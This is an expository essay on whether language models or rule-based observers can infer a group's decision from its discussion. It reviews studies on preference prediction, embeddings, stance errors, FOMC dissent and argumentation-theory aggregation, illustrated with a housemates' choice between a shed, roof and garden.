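Another method skips the labels and asks a language model to predict whether a person would support a proposal. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a voice program interviewed about 90 people for 45 minutes each about their lives and their views on three work-related issues. GPT-4.1 then read each transcript and estimated, from 0 to 100, how much the person would support proposals such as a federal minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour. On average, its predictions matched the positions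 people had given beforehand 82 per cent of the time.

These conditions were favourable because each person spoke alone and at length, with nobody to offend, and the interviewer asked directly about the issues, with questions such as "How do you feel about companies prioritizing local over foreign applicants?" Participants who later saw their predicted position on a chart could also dispute it. The housemates' discussion, by contrast, contains a sentence or two from each speaker, and nobody has asked Dev about the garden.

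### Similar words, different preferences

A program can also turn each statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. If members' statements lay close to the proposals they would support, an observer could estimate a member's support for a proposal by measuring the distance between it and the member's statement. A good compromise would be a point not too far from any member's statement.

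Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, argue that standard embeddings measure the wrong kind of closeness. Developers train them mainly for tasks such as search, where two texts on the same topic should be close. For a group decision, two texts should be close only if the same person would endorse both.

In one example, a speaker says that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the position but keeps nearly all the words. A standard model, sentence-T5-XL, gave the original and this reversal a similarity of 0.87, but gave the original and a paraphrase of it only 0.82. An observer who relied on these numbers would group the first speaker with an opponent.

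The mathematics shows why this can go unnoticed. Let *a* be something a member wrote, *p* a statement that the member prefers and *n* one that the member likes less. The program gets the order right if *a* is more similar to *p* than to *n*, that is, if s(*a*, *p*) − s(*a*, *n*) is greater than zero. This difference is the sum of two parts:

s(*a*, *p*) − s(*a*, *n*) = Δ(stance) + Δ(wording)

Δ(stance) comes from the dimensions that represent positions and values, and Δ(wording) from those that represent vocabulary and style. The usual measure, cosine similarity, gives both parts equal weight. In ordinary discussions, people who agree tend to use similar words, so similar wording usually indicates agreement and the method seems to work. In data from the platforms Polis and Remesh, participants approved of the 20% of statements closest to their own about 15 to 20 percentage points more often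 than the 20% furthest away.

To separate stance from wording, the researchers used a language model to rewrite participants' comments into 875 test cases. Each case has one statement that keeps the comment's wording but reverses its position, and another that keeps the position but changes the wording. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model placed the statement with the same position closer to the original comment; guessing would give 50%.

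| Embedding model | Ordinary comments | Stance and wording conflict | Conflicting cases after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

Two of the models chose the opponent's statement more than nine times in ten. The retraining used invented examples of the same kind, in which relying on the wording gives the wrong answer. The researchers proved that giving less weight to wording reduces a program's expected error on such examples.

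The improvement on real comments was much smaller. Retraining raised sentence-T5-XL from 65.2 to 68.6 per cent, so it still put nearly a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Fitting a separate adjustment for each topic reached 77.6 per cent, but this required participants' votes on that topic. About 50 labelled comparisons were enough to overtake the retrained general model, but an observer who wants to avoid voting altogether doesn't have them. Blair and colleagues advise against using their embeddings as a basis for binding decisions.

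### Models that answer for a member

Researchers can train a model to generate what a member would have said, instead of estimating the member's ranking. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with data from written discussions in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement meant to find common ground. The participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

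The trained models stood in for participants only in criticising the draft. A model received the question, the participant's original opinion, the draft and sometimes other information about the participant, then wrote the criticism. The researchers trained their models on criticisms by 1,828 people and tested them on criticisms by another 462.

They measured success in several ways. They checked the probability the model assigned to the participant's real criticism, and they used a larger language model to compare the imitation with the original. In the most important test, they gave the mediator the imitations instead of the real criticisms, had it revise the draft, and used another model to predict how far each participant would agree with the result. This test reflects their definition of a good representative, which need not use the same words as the person as long as the group reaches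 an outcome that is worth as much to its members.

By this standard the trained models did well. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all, even when models replaced everyone in the group. But no participant read an imitation and confirmed that it represented their view fairly. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the most solid test. They intend their models for simulations, not as substitutes for people accountable for a decision.

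Judging a representative by the outcome can also hide a misreading. When the researchers replaced only one person, the mediator's statement changed little whichever model they used, probably because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. A model could misrepresent a lone dissenter and still pass this test. If a model of Dev argued for the shed instead of the roof, the shed would still be mentioned most, so the outcome would be the same as with the real Dev. The formal definition guards against this by requiring equally good outcomes under a range of procedures, but the experiment used only one mediator.

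In one sample from the study, a participant accepted a compulsory wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained model reproduced both the agreement and the warning. The smaller one misread the participant, producing a response that agreed with the draft and added that it "captures the nuances of the issue well".

### Ways to misread a speaker

The smaller model turned a qualified yes into a plain one, and GPT-5 did much the same with the restaurant chats. In the chats where it was least accurate, GPT-5 labelled 96 per cent of the replies that the experts had called "moderate" as "agreeable". Across all the chats, it mistook 9.7 per cent of neutral attitudes for positive ones but only 3.5 per cent of positive attitudes for neutral ones. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* calls this an "optimism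 bias". A chair who hopes to finish early could make the same mistake with Fay. Changing the instructions made little difference to the scores. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may be better at recognising when someone is only being polite.

Members can also endorse an argument without endorsing its conclusion. Dev may agree that most of the housemates cycle and still want the roof repaired. An observer who notices that he agrees, but not with what, will wrongly count him as the shed's fourth supporter. The observer can also mistake Ana, who wants the shed, for an opponent if she corrects Ben's estimate of its cost. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), which sorts the errors that language models make in conversations among several people, lists failure to understand the target as one of four main types. Sometimes a model loses track of the target when it takes in the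 rest of the conversation.

Devil's advocacy is harder to spot, because the speaker really is arguing for the other side. Suppose Chloe, who wants the shed, asks what the house will do if the roof gives way in January. She may only want to be sure the others have thought about it. Her question supports the roof when read alone, and only her earlier remarks suggest otherwise. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* also lists as errors ignoring a speaker's earlier exchanges and over-reasoning, in which a model builds a whole position from a few cues. An observer who looks harder for hidden meanings will therefore catch some devil's advocates, but may also mistake sincere speakers for them.

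A member who is being ironic says the opposite of what they mean. "Lovely, another winter with buckets in the hall" is in effect a vote for the roof. Sarcasm, the last of the four types of error, seems to be a particular weakness of language models. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* cites a 2025 comparison by Bojić and colleagues, which found that models judged sentiment as well as people did but struggled with sarcasm.

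An observer may also record a view that the member has since given up. *StanceFlip* (2026) tests whether models can predict that someone in a conversation will change position, and whether they can identify what caused the change. On cases involving sarcasm or visual metaphor, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 54.55 per cent for predicting the change, but much lower when it had to identify the cause. A system built for the task did considerably better. The cause matters to an observer because it affects what the member will want next. If Ben gave up on the shed because of Eli's remark about the permit, he will probably want it again once the permit arrives, but he may not if somebody persuaded him that the leak was urgent.

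The latest remark isn't always the best guide to what a group chose. In eight of the 47 restaurant chats, GPT-5 failed to identify the group's choice at least once in repeated runs. Among chats where the friends had named or linked to their chosen restaurant, nearly all the errors came from two. In one, the friends had almost decided when they began discussing a different restaurant. In the other, after the group had decided, someone posted a link to a different restaurant that they had forgotten to include earlier.

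A member's preference can be misread in these ways only if it already exists. Gus may have no opinion about the garden until somebody asks him, and his answer may then depend on whether the question is "Would you like a garden?" or "Would you rather have a garden than a dry bedroom?" Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, so observers can seldom capture them objectively. They also argue that a group has no will independent of the procedure for finding it, only better or worse representations of one. They would use these representations to suggest directions, and they warn against making them binding.

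If they are right, reading the discussion more carefully can't solve this part of the problem. An observer who concludes that Gus wants the garden may be neither right nor wrong, because Gus may not have a preference yet. A ballot would also push him into an answer he didn't have before, but he would at least have to make up his own mind.

Finally, an observer may read some people less accurately than others because of how they speak. An embedding that gives weight to style can place two members who agree far apart if one writes in careful paragraphs and the other in slang. A chair may mistake a confident manner for a strong preference. Such errors can affect the same people at every meeting, unlike chance mishearings. Members can also mislead an observer on purpose, and those who say nothing give the observer even less to go on than Fay did.

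### From misread members to a misread group

Suppose the seven housemates have narrowed the choice to two options, and each prefers one of them. An observer identifies each person's preference correctly 85 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 82 per cent that Fulay and colleagues reached after long interviews. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so misreading Ana doesn't make the observer more likely to misread Ben.

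If seven members split 4 to 3 and the observer has an independent 0.85 chance of reading each one correctly, the observer announces the right winner when at least four members appear to support it. The chance of reading all four majority members correctly is 0.85⁴, or 0.522, and the other three readings then don't matter. The chance of reading exactly three of the four correctly is 0.368. The observer must then also mistake at least one minority member for a supporter, which has a chance of 0.386, so this combination contributes 0.368 × 0.386, or 0.142. The remaining combinations add 0.006, for a total of 0.670.

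The observer therefore finds the true majority about 67 per cent of the time, and more than a fifth of those successes depend on errors cancelling out. The figure rises to 87 per cent for a 5 to 2 split and 96 per cent for 6 to 1. Whatever the split, the chance of reading all seven people correctly is 32 per cent. Reading the discussion works well when nearly everyone agrees and the winner is obvious anyway, but badly when opinion is close and the housemates most need an accurate count.

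A larger group makes the majority easier to identify if the observer's errors are independent. If 700 people are split 400 to 300, an observer who reads each person correctly 85 per cent of the time will almost always identify the majority, because the errors on the two sides largely cancel out.

Misreadings don't balance out if the observer mostly errs in one direction. Suppose an optimistic observer never misreads a supporter of a proposal but takes 30 per cent of opponents for supporters. If supporters and opponents are equally common overall, this observer is right 85 per cent of the time. But when four of seven housemates oppose the proposal, the observer identifies the majority only by reading all four opponents correctly, and the chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. The problem is worse in a larger group. If 400 people oppose a proposal and 300 support it, the observer will count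 about 420 supporters and will almost certainly announce that it has passed.

An accuracy score for individuals can therefore be a poor guide to whether the observer has understood the group. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* tested this on data from online consultations. Four of these had not been used in research before, and together they covered about 90,000 participants, more than a million votes and 22 languages. In such consultations people submit far more proposals than anyone can read, so each participant votes on only a few, and programs infer their votes on the rest.

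The programs in this evaluation predicted missing votes from other votes, sometimes using the proposals' wording as well. They didn't have to interpret a discussion, so they avoided most of the misreadings described above. The researchers hid some votes, had each program predict them, and checked both the individual predictions and the overall pattern.

They give an example of a program that predicts 75 per cent of the hidden votes correctly but reduces approval for a popular proposal from 80 to 40 per cent. In another example, one group supports the first of two proposals and opposes the second, while another group holds the opposite views. A program that predicts 50 per cent support for both proposals in both groups makes the groups look identical. An ordinary test of fairness would not detect this, because the program is equally inaccurate for everyone.

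In the actual tests, programs with similar accuracy differed considerably in how well they preserved the group's pattern of opinion. The most accurate program ranked only fifth at producing plausible approval rates for the proposals, fifth at keeping like-minded participants together and sixth at preserving each group's level of approval. Across programs and consultations, accuracy explained only 5 per cent of the variation in the first measure, 14 per cent in the second and 13 per cent in the third.

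The researchers judged that no program was good enough. They measured the distortion of each proposal's support by the error for the group whose approval rate the program had got most wrong, and even the best program was off by an average of 21.7 percentage points. No program produced statistically plausible approval rates for more than 95 per cent of the proposals in any consultation. Prediction quality also varied between languages. Giving the programs more votes from each participant made them more accurate and reduced the errors for groups, but it hardly improved the approval rates, which suggests that a shortage of data isn't the only problem.

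### Whether ballots do any better

A supporter of reading discussions could reply that votes also misrepresent what people want. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is a good place to test this because its members discuss each decision before voting on it, and researchers can study records of both.

The committee's votes hide disagreement. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes many meetings at which members proposed two, three or more policies, although votes against the final decision were rare. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) attributes the rarity of dissent to a strong norm that members vote against a decision only if they feel very strongly that it is wrong.

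Meade's article *The FOMC* (2005) compared what members of the Federal Open Market Committee said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997. A table in the article shows that voting members voiced disagreement over the interest rate 11.8 per cent of the time, and non-voting members 19.3 per cent. The abstract gives the official rate of dissent as 7.5 per cent. If everyone who voted against a decision also spoke against it, more than a third of the disagreement voiced by voting members did not show up in their votes. The abstract puts disagreement in discussion at around 30 per cent, so the table's lower figures are the more cautious ones to use.

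Disagreement that appears in the committee's minutes but not in the vote also contains useful information. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, added an index of this "hidden dissent" to forecasts of economic growth that already drew on 123 public data series. The index reduced the forecasting error by 4.1 per cent overall and by 5.6 per cent for the middle of the range of possible outcomes. The committee's own statements about the balance of risks didn't improve the forecasts.

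So the reply is right that a ballot can miss what a discussion reveals, but this doesn't show that an observer could replace the ballot. The index measures how much the committee disagrees, which is easier than working out what each member wants. When Ortiz and Rodrigo used scores for individual speakers from full transcripts, the forecasts did not improve. They improved only with the minutes, which already summarise the range of views and how widely members held them.

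Inferring preferences from discussion also depends on votes more than it seems to. The researchers who built the index trained their program to recognise disagreement using the language of members who had formally dissented. Blair and colleagues got their best results by fitting embeddings to votes, and the evaluation of the online consultations checked predictions against hidden votes. Without votes, an observer would find it much harder to learn how members of a particular group express support, or to discover a mistake.

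Ballots are also unusually poor at showing what the committee's members prefer. Members vote on the record and care about presenting a united front, so one who votes in favour may only be willing to accept the decision. A secret ballot among the housemates would put much less pressure on Fay to go along with the others.

Even where ballots and observers are equally inaccurate, different people make the errors. If Fay votes for the shed to keep the peace, that is her choice, and she can vote differently next time. But if an observer records her as a supporter of the garden because of one polite remark, she had no say in the error and may never find out about it.

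## Deciding from the arguments and how they bear on one another

An observer could set preferences aside, work out how the arguments bear on one another, and choose the option whose case holds up against the objections. If Eli is right that the house can't get a permit, it hardly matters how many housemates want a shed. A chair who follows Resnick's advice does something similar by putting one unanswered objection ahead of a hundred supporters. Researchers in argumentation theory, a field between logic and computer science, have turned this approach into exact rules that a program can follow.

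### Which arguments survive

Most of these rules build on a model the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. He reduced a discussion to an argument graph, a diagram with a point for each argument and an arrow wherever one argument attacks another. Formally, the graph is a pair ⟨A, →⟩, where A is a finite set of arguments and a → b means a attacks b. The graph leaves out who made each argument and how many people agree with it.

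Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, give the usual conditions for reading such a graph. The reader accepts an argument if and only if they reject all its attackers, and rejects it if and only if they accept at least one of them. Any other argument is undecided.

Several readings of the same graph can meet these conditions. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, a reader may accept one and reject the other, do the reverse, or leave both undecided. The grounded rule picks the most cautious reading, which an observer can find step by step:

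1. Accept every argument that has no attackers left standing.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes, and leave whatever remains undecided.

The arguments accepted in this way are the acceptable ones under the grounded rule.

The housemates can afford only one of their three options, so each option attacks the other two. Eli's remark about the permit attacks the shed. Ben's remark that the house paid for the garden last year attacks the garden, assuming he meant that the garden has had its turn. Nobody has attacked either remark.

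| Round | The observer accepts | The observer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eli's objection, Ben's objection | Shed, garden |
| 2 | Roof | Nothing new |

In the second round the roof has no attackers left, because the observer has already rejected the shed and the garden. The roof wins, although only Dev spoke for it and three housemates wanted a shed.

Now suppose Chloe replies that the council has changed the permit rule. Her reply attacks Eli's objection, and nobody attacks her reply.

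| Round | The observer accepts | The observer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chloe's reply, Ben's objection | Eli's objection, garden |
| 2 | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The shed and the roof now have only each other as attackers, so both remain undecided. The observer has ruled out the garden but needs some other way to choose between the remaining two. Counting supporters would favor the shed by three to one. Chloe's reply affects the result whether or not it is true, so a dishonest member could influence the decision by making a false claim.

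Dev's reason for repairing the roof had no effect on either result. Even if he had never mentioned the cost of the leak, the roof would have won the first time because its rivals were defeated. Dung's graph contains only attacks, so an observer who wants to count reasons in favour has to add a second kind of arrow, for support. *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2016) uses such a graph, with simple rules for chains of arrows. An argument indirectly supports the shed if it supports one of the shed's supporters or attacks one of its attackers. It counts against the shed if it attacks a supporter or supports an attacker. By these rules, Chloe's reply about the permit indirectly supports the shed.

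Rosenfeld and Kraus also calculate what share of the arguments bearing on a claim support it, and use this to predict what people will say. An observer who used the figure to decide would choose the roof over the shed, largely because nobody had criticised the roof. Leaving aside the arrows between the options themselves, the shed has two arguments for it, the number of cyclists and Chloe's reply, and one against. The roof has one for it and none against, so it would score 100 per cent to the shed's 67.

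### Who draws the arrows

The roof's original win also depends on an arrow that Ben may not have intended. He said only that the house had paid for the garden last year. He may have meant that it was time to spend money on something else, or that the house should look after what it had already paid for. If the observer leaves out this arrow, Eli's objection still defeats the shed, but the roof and the garden then attack each other and both remain undecided. Two observers with the same record could therefore disagree about whether the housemates have reached a decision. One misread remark can change the outcome here however many people have spoken, whereas it would change a count of positions by one.

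The grounded rule also gives every surviving attack the same force. If the house can't get a permit, it can't have a shed this year. Having paid for the garden last year is at most a reason to prefer something else, yet the observer rejects both options just as firmly. Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, mention models that give attacks different weights, which members can set by voting on the arguments. Weights make the rule less crude, but setting them by vote brings back the counting that the observer was trying to avoid.

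Ebbinghaus ran a trial in which the members drew the arrows between arguments themselves. Computer science students in Düsseldorf had 20,000 euros to spend on improving the teaching they received. They argued through a program called D-BAS, which showed each student arguments that others had made, asked for a response, and stored the responses as a graph.

D-BAS distinguishes three ways to attack an argument, such as Dev's for repairing the roof. One housemate might rebut it by giving a reason against the same conclusion, for example that the repair would make the house unlivable for a month. Another might undermine it by denying Dev's reason and saying that the leak isn't getting any worse. A third might undercut it by agreeing that the repair will cost more next year but pointing out that the landlord will have to pay, so the higher cost is no reason to spend the housemates' money.

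Fifty-two students took part in the discussion and made 197 arguments, a large share of which came from a few people. Many contributions didn't fit the graph. Some students put two arguments into one entry. Another entry proposed coffee machines like the ones in the business administration building, but D-BAS had no place for an example that neither attacked nor supported anything. Somebody proposed a 3D printer for 1,000 euros, and somebody else proposed printing material for 1,337 euros. D-BAS treated these as separate proposals, although the material would be useless without the printer.

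At least one student argued against a proposal by saying that it was good but another was better. D-BAS couldn't represent this, because it didn't allow one proposal to serve as an argument against another. The housemates' graph allows it, but an observer could still mistake someone who makes this kind of argument for an opponent of the proposal.

The students also couldn't determine by argument what the department was able to do. The published rules gave better Wi-Fi as an example of something outside its control, but students proposed it anyway and argued that so much money ought to make it possible. The organisers had to add a week to check and clarify the proposals, and only eight of 21 reached the final stage. Ebbinghaus concluded that someone needs to check such proposals against an outside source. For the housemates, that would mean ringing the council about the permit.

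### From an argument graph to a budget

Ebbinghaus used the graph only to inform the students' vote. Beside each proposal, students could see up to three randomly chosen arguments for it and three against, and they could open the full list.

Each student approved as many proposals as they liked and ranked them. A first choice received eight points, because the longest list anyone submitted had eight proposals. A second choice received seven, and so on, and unlisted proposals received none. The program went through the proposals from the highest total to the lowest and funded each one that still fitted the budget of 20,000 euros. Five proposals won, at a total cost of 18,650 euros. Courses leading to professional certificates came second on points but weren't funded, because they would have cost the whole budget and the top-scoring proposal, for more programming courses, had already used 1,000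 euros.

Nobody worked out what the grounded rule would have funded, so the trial can't show whether the rule would have produced good decisions. The two procedures might give very different results, since most of the 142 voters had added nothing to the graph.

The "observing, deciding agent" that Ebbinghaus suggested for the future would go beyond this by anticipating people's choices from how they behaved in the argument, rather than simply applying the grounded rule. It could also ask members directly about an option if their opinion would help it decide. For the family choosing between a cat and a dog, it would analyse how the arguments related to each person. This matters because an objection about cat hair means something different from a daughter with an allergy than from an uncle who visits at Christmas, yet Dung's graph would show the same arrow for both.

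Based on the trial, Ebbinghaus also thought that a group might argue and vote without supervision if the decision was less significant and didn't depend on resources outside the system's control. A decision about a family pet arguably fits those conditions better than one about a shed that needs planning permission.

### When the reasons and the conclusion get different majorities

So far the observer has judged which arguments survive. A group may prefer its members to judge this instead. The observer then has to combine their judgements, which can go wrong even if every member reasons perfectly.

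Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges find that there was a contract, and two find that the defendant broke it, yet two also conclude that the defendant owes nothing. The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma, for which Awad and colleagues cite a 2001 work by the philosopher Philip Pettit.

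The defendant wins if the court counts votes on the conclusion, but loses if it counts votes on each premise and applies the law to the results. An observer who counts positions uses the first method, and one who works from the members' judgements of the arguments uses the second. The housemates could face the same problem if a shed needed both a permit and enough room in the yard. Most of them might think the permit was available, and most might think there was room, while only one believed both.

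Awad and colleagues compare two families of rules for combining judgements about an argument graph. The plurality rule labels each argument separately as accepted, rejected or undecided, whichever most members chose. It always preserves a unanimous judgement, but the resulting labels may contradict one another, as the majority's answers do in the court. The cautious rules, which Martin Caminada and Gabriella Pigozzi proposed in 2011, never accept an argument that any member rejects or reject one that any member accepts. Their results are always consistent, and every member can defend them in public. But they often leave the group undecided, and adjusting the labels to make them consistent can override a judgement that all the members share.

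To find out which principle people prefer, the researchers had 400 people in the United States each read six short stories about a committee of ten. In one, an expert advises the government to stock up on flu medicine. Journalists say the expert has a financial interest in the manufacturers, but the expert's employer denies it. Six committee members believe the employer and four believe the journalists. Participants had to say whether the committee should recommend buying the medicine or declare itself undecided and postpone the matter.

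Participants followed the majority in 64 per cent of their answers. Across the experiment's sixteen combinations of conditions, they significantly preferred the majority's result in eleven and indecision in none. They were less willing to follow the majority when the decision would harm an individual, for example by banning a footballer for three games (59 per cent of answers, compared with 68 per cent when nobody would be harmed). They were also less comfortable overriding four members than one. Telling participants that every committee member would have to defend the decision, or share the blame for a mistake, made no significant difference. This counts against the cautious rules, whose main advantage was supposed to be a result that everybody can defend.

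The participants judged these committees from outside, and might have felt differently as one of the four members. Unlike in the housemates' case, nobody in the stories had to choose between a popular option and a less popular one with a better case, because the committee's majority accepted the arguments that led to the recommendation. The experiment suggests that people would rather have a decision than wait for complete agreement about the arguments. It doesn't suggest that they would reject the shed because of Eli's objection when three people support it.

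### When members disagree about what follows from what

Members may also disagree about the arrows. Dev could accept that most of the housemates cycle but deny that this is a reason to buy a shed. *A model to support collective reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2020) lets members express such disagreements. Each member rates every statement from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), and every link between statements from 0 (thinks the reasoning is wrong) to 1 (fully accepts it).

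The example is a proposed sports centre. One resident has a sporty family and rates the centre at 0.9. She barely accepts that building it would destroy the neighbourhood's character by demolishing old buildings, rating that link at 0.2, and she is neutral about losing the character. A retired man fully accepts the link, and he rates the loss of character at −1 and the centre at −0.5.

The model compares a member's rating of a proposal with their ratings of its consequences. To do this it calculates an average in which a consequence counts for more if the member is more convinced that it will follow:

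estimate = sum of (link rating × rating of the consequence) / sum of link ratings

For the resident with the sporty family, two links lead to a loss of character, which she rates at 0, and two others lead to consequences that she rates at 0.7 and 1:

(0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 1 × 1) / (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 1) = 0.59

She likes the centre somewhat more than her opinions of its consequences suggest. Ganzer and colleagues call an opinion coherent if, for every statement, the two figures differ by no more than an amount set in advance. They don't require members' opinions to be coherent, because people's opinions often aren't.

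Several rules can then produce the group's rating of a proposal. The direct rule averages members' ratings of the proposal itself. The indirect rule averages the estimates from their views of its consequences. The recursive rule starts with the consequences that lead to nothing further, averages members' ratings of them, and works back through the graph to the proposal, ignoring what members said about everything in between.

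In the example, three residents' opinions give the sports centre a slightly favourable rating of about 0.08 under the indirect rule. The recursive rule gives −0.33, because the graph ends in two consequences, the loss of character and higher property values, and the residents' average rating for each is −0.33, so every figure calculated from them is also −0.33. Depending on the rule, an observer could report that the same three people were mildly in favour of the centre or clearly against it.

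Ganzer and colleagues generally favour the recursive rule and its variants for real debates. It always produces a coherent group opinion, even if the members' own opinions are incoherent and they disagree about the links. But it can reject something that everyone wants. Suppose all seven housemates rate the shed at 1. They agree that a shed would lead to more cycling, which they also rate at 1, and that more cycling would lead to mud in the hall, which they rate at −1. The recursive rule starts with the mud, gives cycling −1 because of the mud, and gives the shed −1, the lowest possible rating, because of the cycling.

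A natural remedy is to mix the recursive result with the members' direct ratings of the proposal. Let α be the weight of the direct ratings and ε the largest difference that still counts as coherent, which is below 1 in the model. To guarantee that a proposal gets a positive result when everyone rates it at 1, α must be greater than 1/2. To guarantee a coherent group opinion, α must be less than ε/2, and therefore less than 1/2. No mixture can guarantee both unless the members already hold coherent opinions and agree about the links. The observer has to decide whether it is worse to produce an incoherent group opinion or to turn down a proposal that every member supports.

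Collecting the ratings would be much harder than doing the calculations. The researchers' program took less than 1.6 seconds even for simulated debates with 200 statements and five million participants. But even the small sports centre example needs twelve numbers from each resident, for six statements and six links, where a vote would need one answer. An observer who has only an ordinary discussion will have to guess nearly all of those numbers.

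### Combining arguments with votes

Bernreiter and colleagues ask less of the members, who only mark the comments they approve of. Somebody else adds the attacks between comments. The method then finds viewpoints, which are sets of comments that don't attack one another and that answer every attack from outside. It considers only the sets that can't be made any larger. After Chloe's reply about the permit, the housemates have two viewpoints. One contains the shed and the other the roof, and both contain Chloe's reply and Ben's objection to the garden.

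They tried this on eight comments from an online discussion about electoral reform in Canada, covering the existing system and its alternatives, and marked by hand which comments attacked which. The resulting graph had eight viewpoints, but few participants approved exactly the comments in any one of them. The most common ballot came from 33 people, who approved only the comment that a party's share of seats should reflect its share of the vote. That comment couldn't be defended against the attack on it without another comment. Seven people approved a combination of comments that attacked one another.

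The researchers score how well a selection of viewpoints represents a participant by the largest share of the participant's approved comments that any one viewpoint contains. When they chose two viewpoints to maximise the average score, the average was 0.938, but at least one participant scored 0. When they maximised the score of the worst-represented participant instead, the average fell only to 0.936 and nobody scored less than 0.5. The second selection represented the minority better. It included a viewpoint with both comments in favour of the existing electoral system, whereas the first had split them up and dropped one.

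Fay's case shows a drawback of the method. She spoke only for the garden, which neither of the housemates' viewpoints includes, so she scores 0. The researchers also offer an alternative score, which compares what a participant gets with the most they could get from any viewpoint. No viewpoint can include the garden while Ben's objection stands, so the most Fay could get is 0, and the alternative score gives her a perfect 1. An observer could then report that the viewpoints fully represented her, even though they left out the only thing she spoke for.

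This follows from an assumption about what approvals mean. Bernreiter and colleagues suppose that participants are rational and would reach a consistent, defensible point of view if they considered all the arguments for long enough. They treat a ballot as incomplete evidence of that view. On this reading, Fay would give up the garden once she had thought about Ben's objection, but she may have thought about it already and still want a garden.

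The method gives a group a short list of viewpoints to consider and leaves the decision to them. The housemates' observer could present the shed and the roof as finalists and then ask everyone to choose. Finding the best selection can be slow. With 23 to 27 viewpoints to choose from, the researchers' exact method finished only one of 30 simulated discussions within 45 seconds. A shortcut that adds one viewpoint at a time finished all 30, in an average of 0.06 seconds, and its selections were usually nearly as good. The more serious difficulty is again who draws the arrows. Bernreiter and colleagues suggest a moderator, the participants or software, and warn that a moderator has to be fair to keep personal bias out of the graph.

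### What people say next

All these methods assume that a discussion brings out the arguments that matter. In experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, Rosenfeld and Kraus studied how people choose their arguments.

In one experiment, 142 people read six short dialogues and picked the next line of each from four options. In one dialogue, a person tells their spouse that they should buy an SUV, and the spouse replies that it is too expensive. The first person can then say that banks offer good car loans, that interest rates will be high, that SUVs are safe, or that taxes on SUVs are high. According to argumentation theory, the remark about loans is the weakest, because the remark about interest rates attacks it and nothing attacks the other three. The remark about loans was the most popular choice, picked by 37 per cent of participants.

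Across the six dialogues, 67 per cent of participants' choices were arguments that the theory accepts, but each dialogue offered more than one such argument. Someone using the theory to predict a participant's exact choice would have been right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random and 43 per cent for always naming the most popular answer. In recorded telephone conversations about capital punishment and jury trials, and in online chats about flu vaccination, 22 per cent of the speakers contradicted their own arguments.

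Programs trained on other people's discussions did much better. A human expert had sorted what people said in the telephone conversations about capital punishment into 30 arguments. A program used what the two speakers had said so far to predict which argument one of them would make next. The correct argument was among its top three predictions 71 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on how much of the conversation it had been given.

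That figure doesn't measure how well a program identifies what somebody wants. A program might correctly predict that Dev's next remark will be about mould without identifying whether he prefers the garden to the shed.

The theory's poor record at prediction also doesn't make it a bad standard for decisions. It is meant to identify which arguments hold up, and people can be persuaded by ones that don't. The results are more troubling for an observer who takes silence after an objection as a sign that nobody could answer it. In these experiments, one of the best predictors of a speaker's next argument was how directly it bore on the last one. People tend to answer whatever somebody has just said. In the housemates' discussion, Ben's remark about the garden came straight after Eli's about the permit, so perhaps Chloe knew about the new permit rule all along and the conversation moved on. Before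 rejecting the shed, the observer should ask whether anyone has an answer to Eli. This is a kind of confirmation step that tests a single objection instead of the whole decision.

### Winning the argument and being wanted

An option can win the argument even if the group doesn't want it. The roof came first because nobody had answered the objections to the shed and the garden, but that doesn't show how many housemates would like their money spent on it. If the observer ordered the repair, Ana could fairly complain that nobody had asked her what her second choice was. The recursive rule can even reject a shed that every housemate wants, which is hard to justify in a procedure that claims to carry out a group's wishes.

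A defender of these methods can reply that wishes depend on beliefs, and that a group shouldn't act on beliefs that its own discussion has shown to be false. Ana, Ben and Chloe want a shed they can use. If the house can't build one this year, an observer who spends their money on it anyway doesn't give them what they asked for. Giving reasons also lets the losers dispute the decision, just as objectors can when a chair explains a ruling. If Ana hears that the shed lost because of the permit, she can ring the council and report back if the answer is different.

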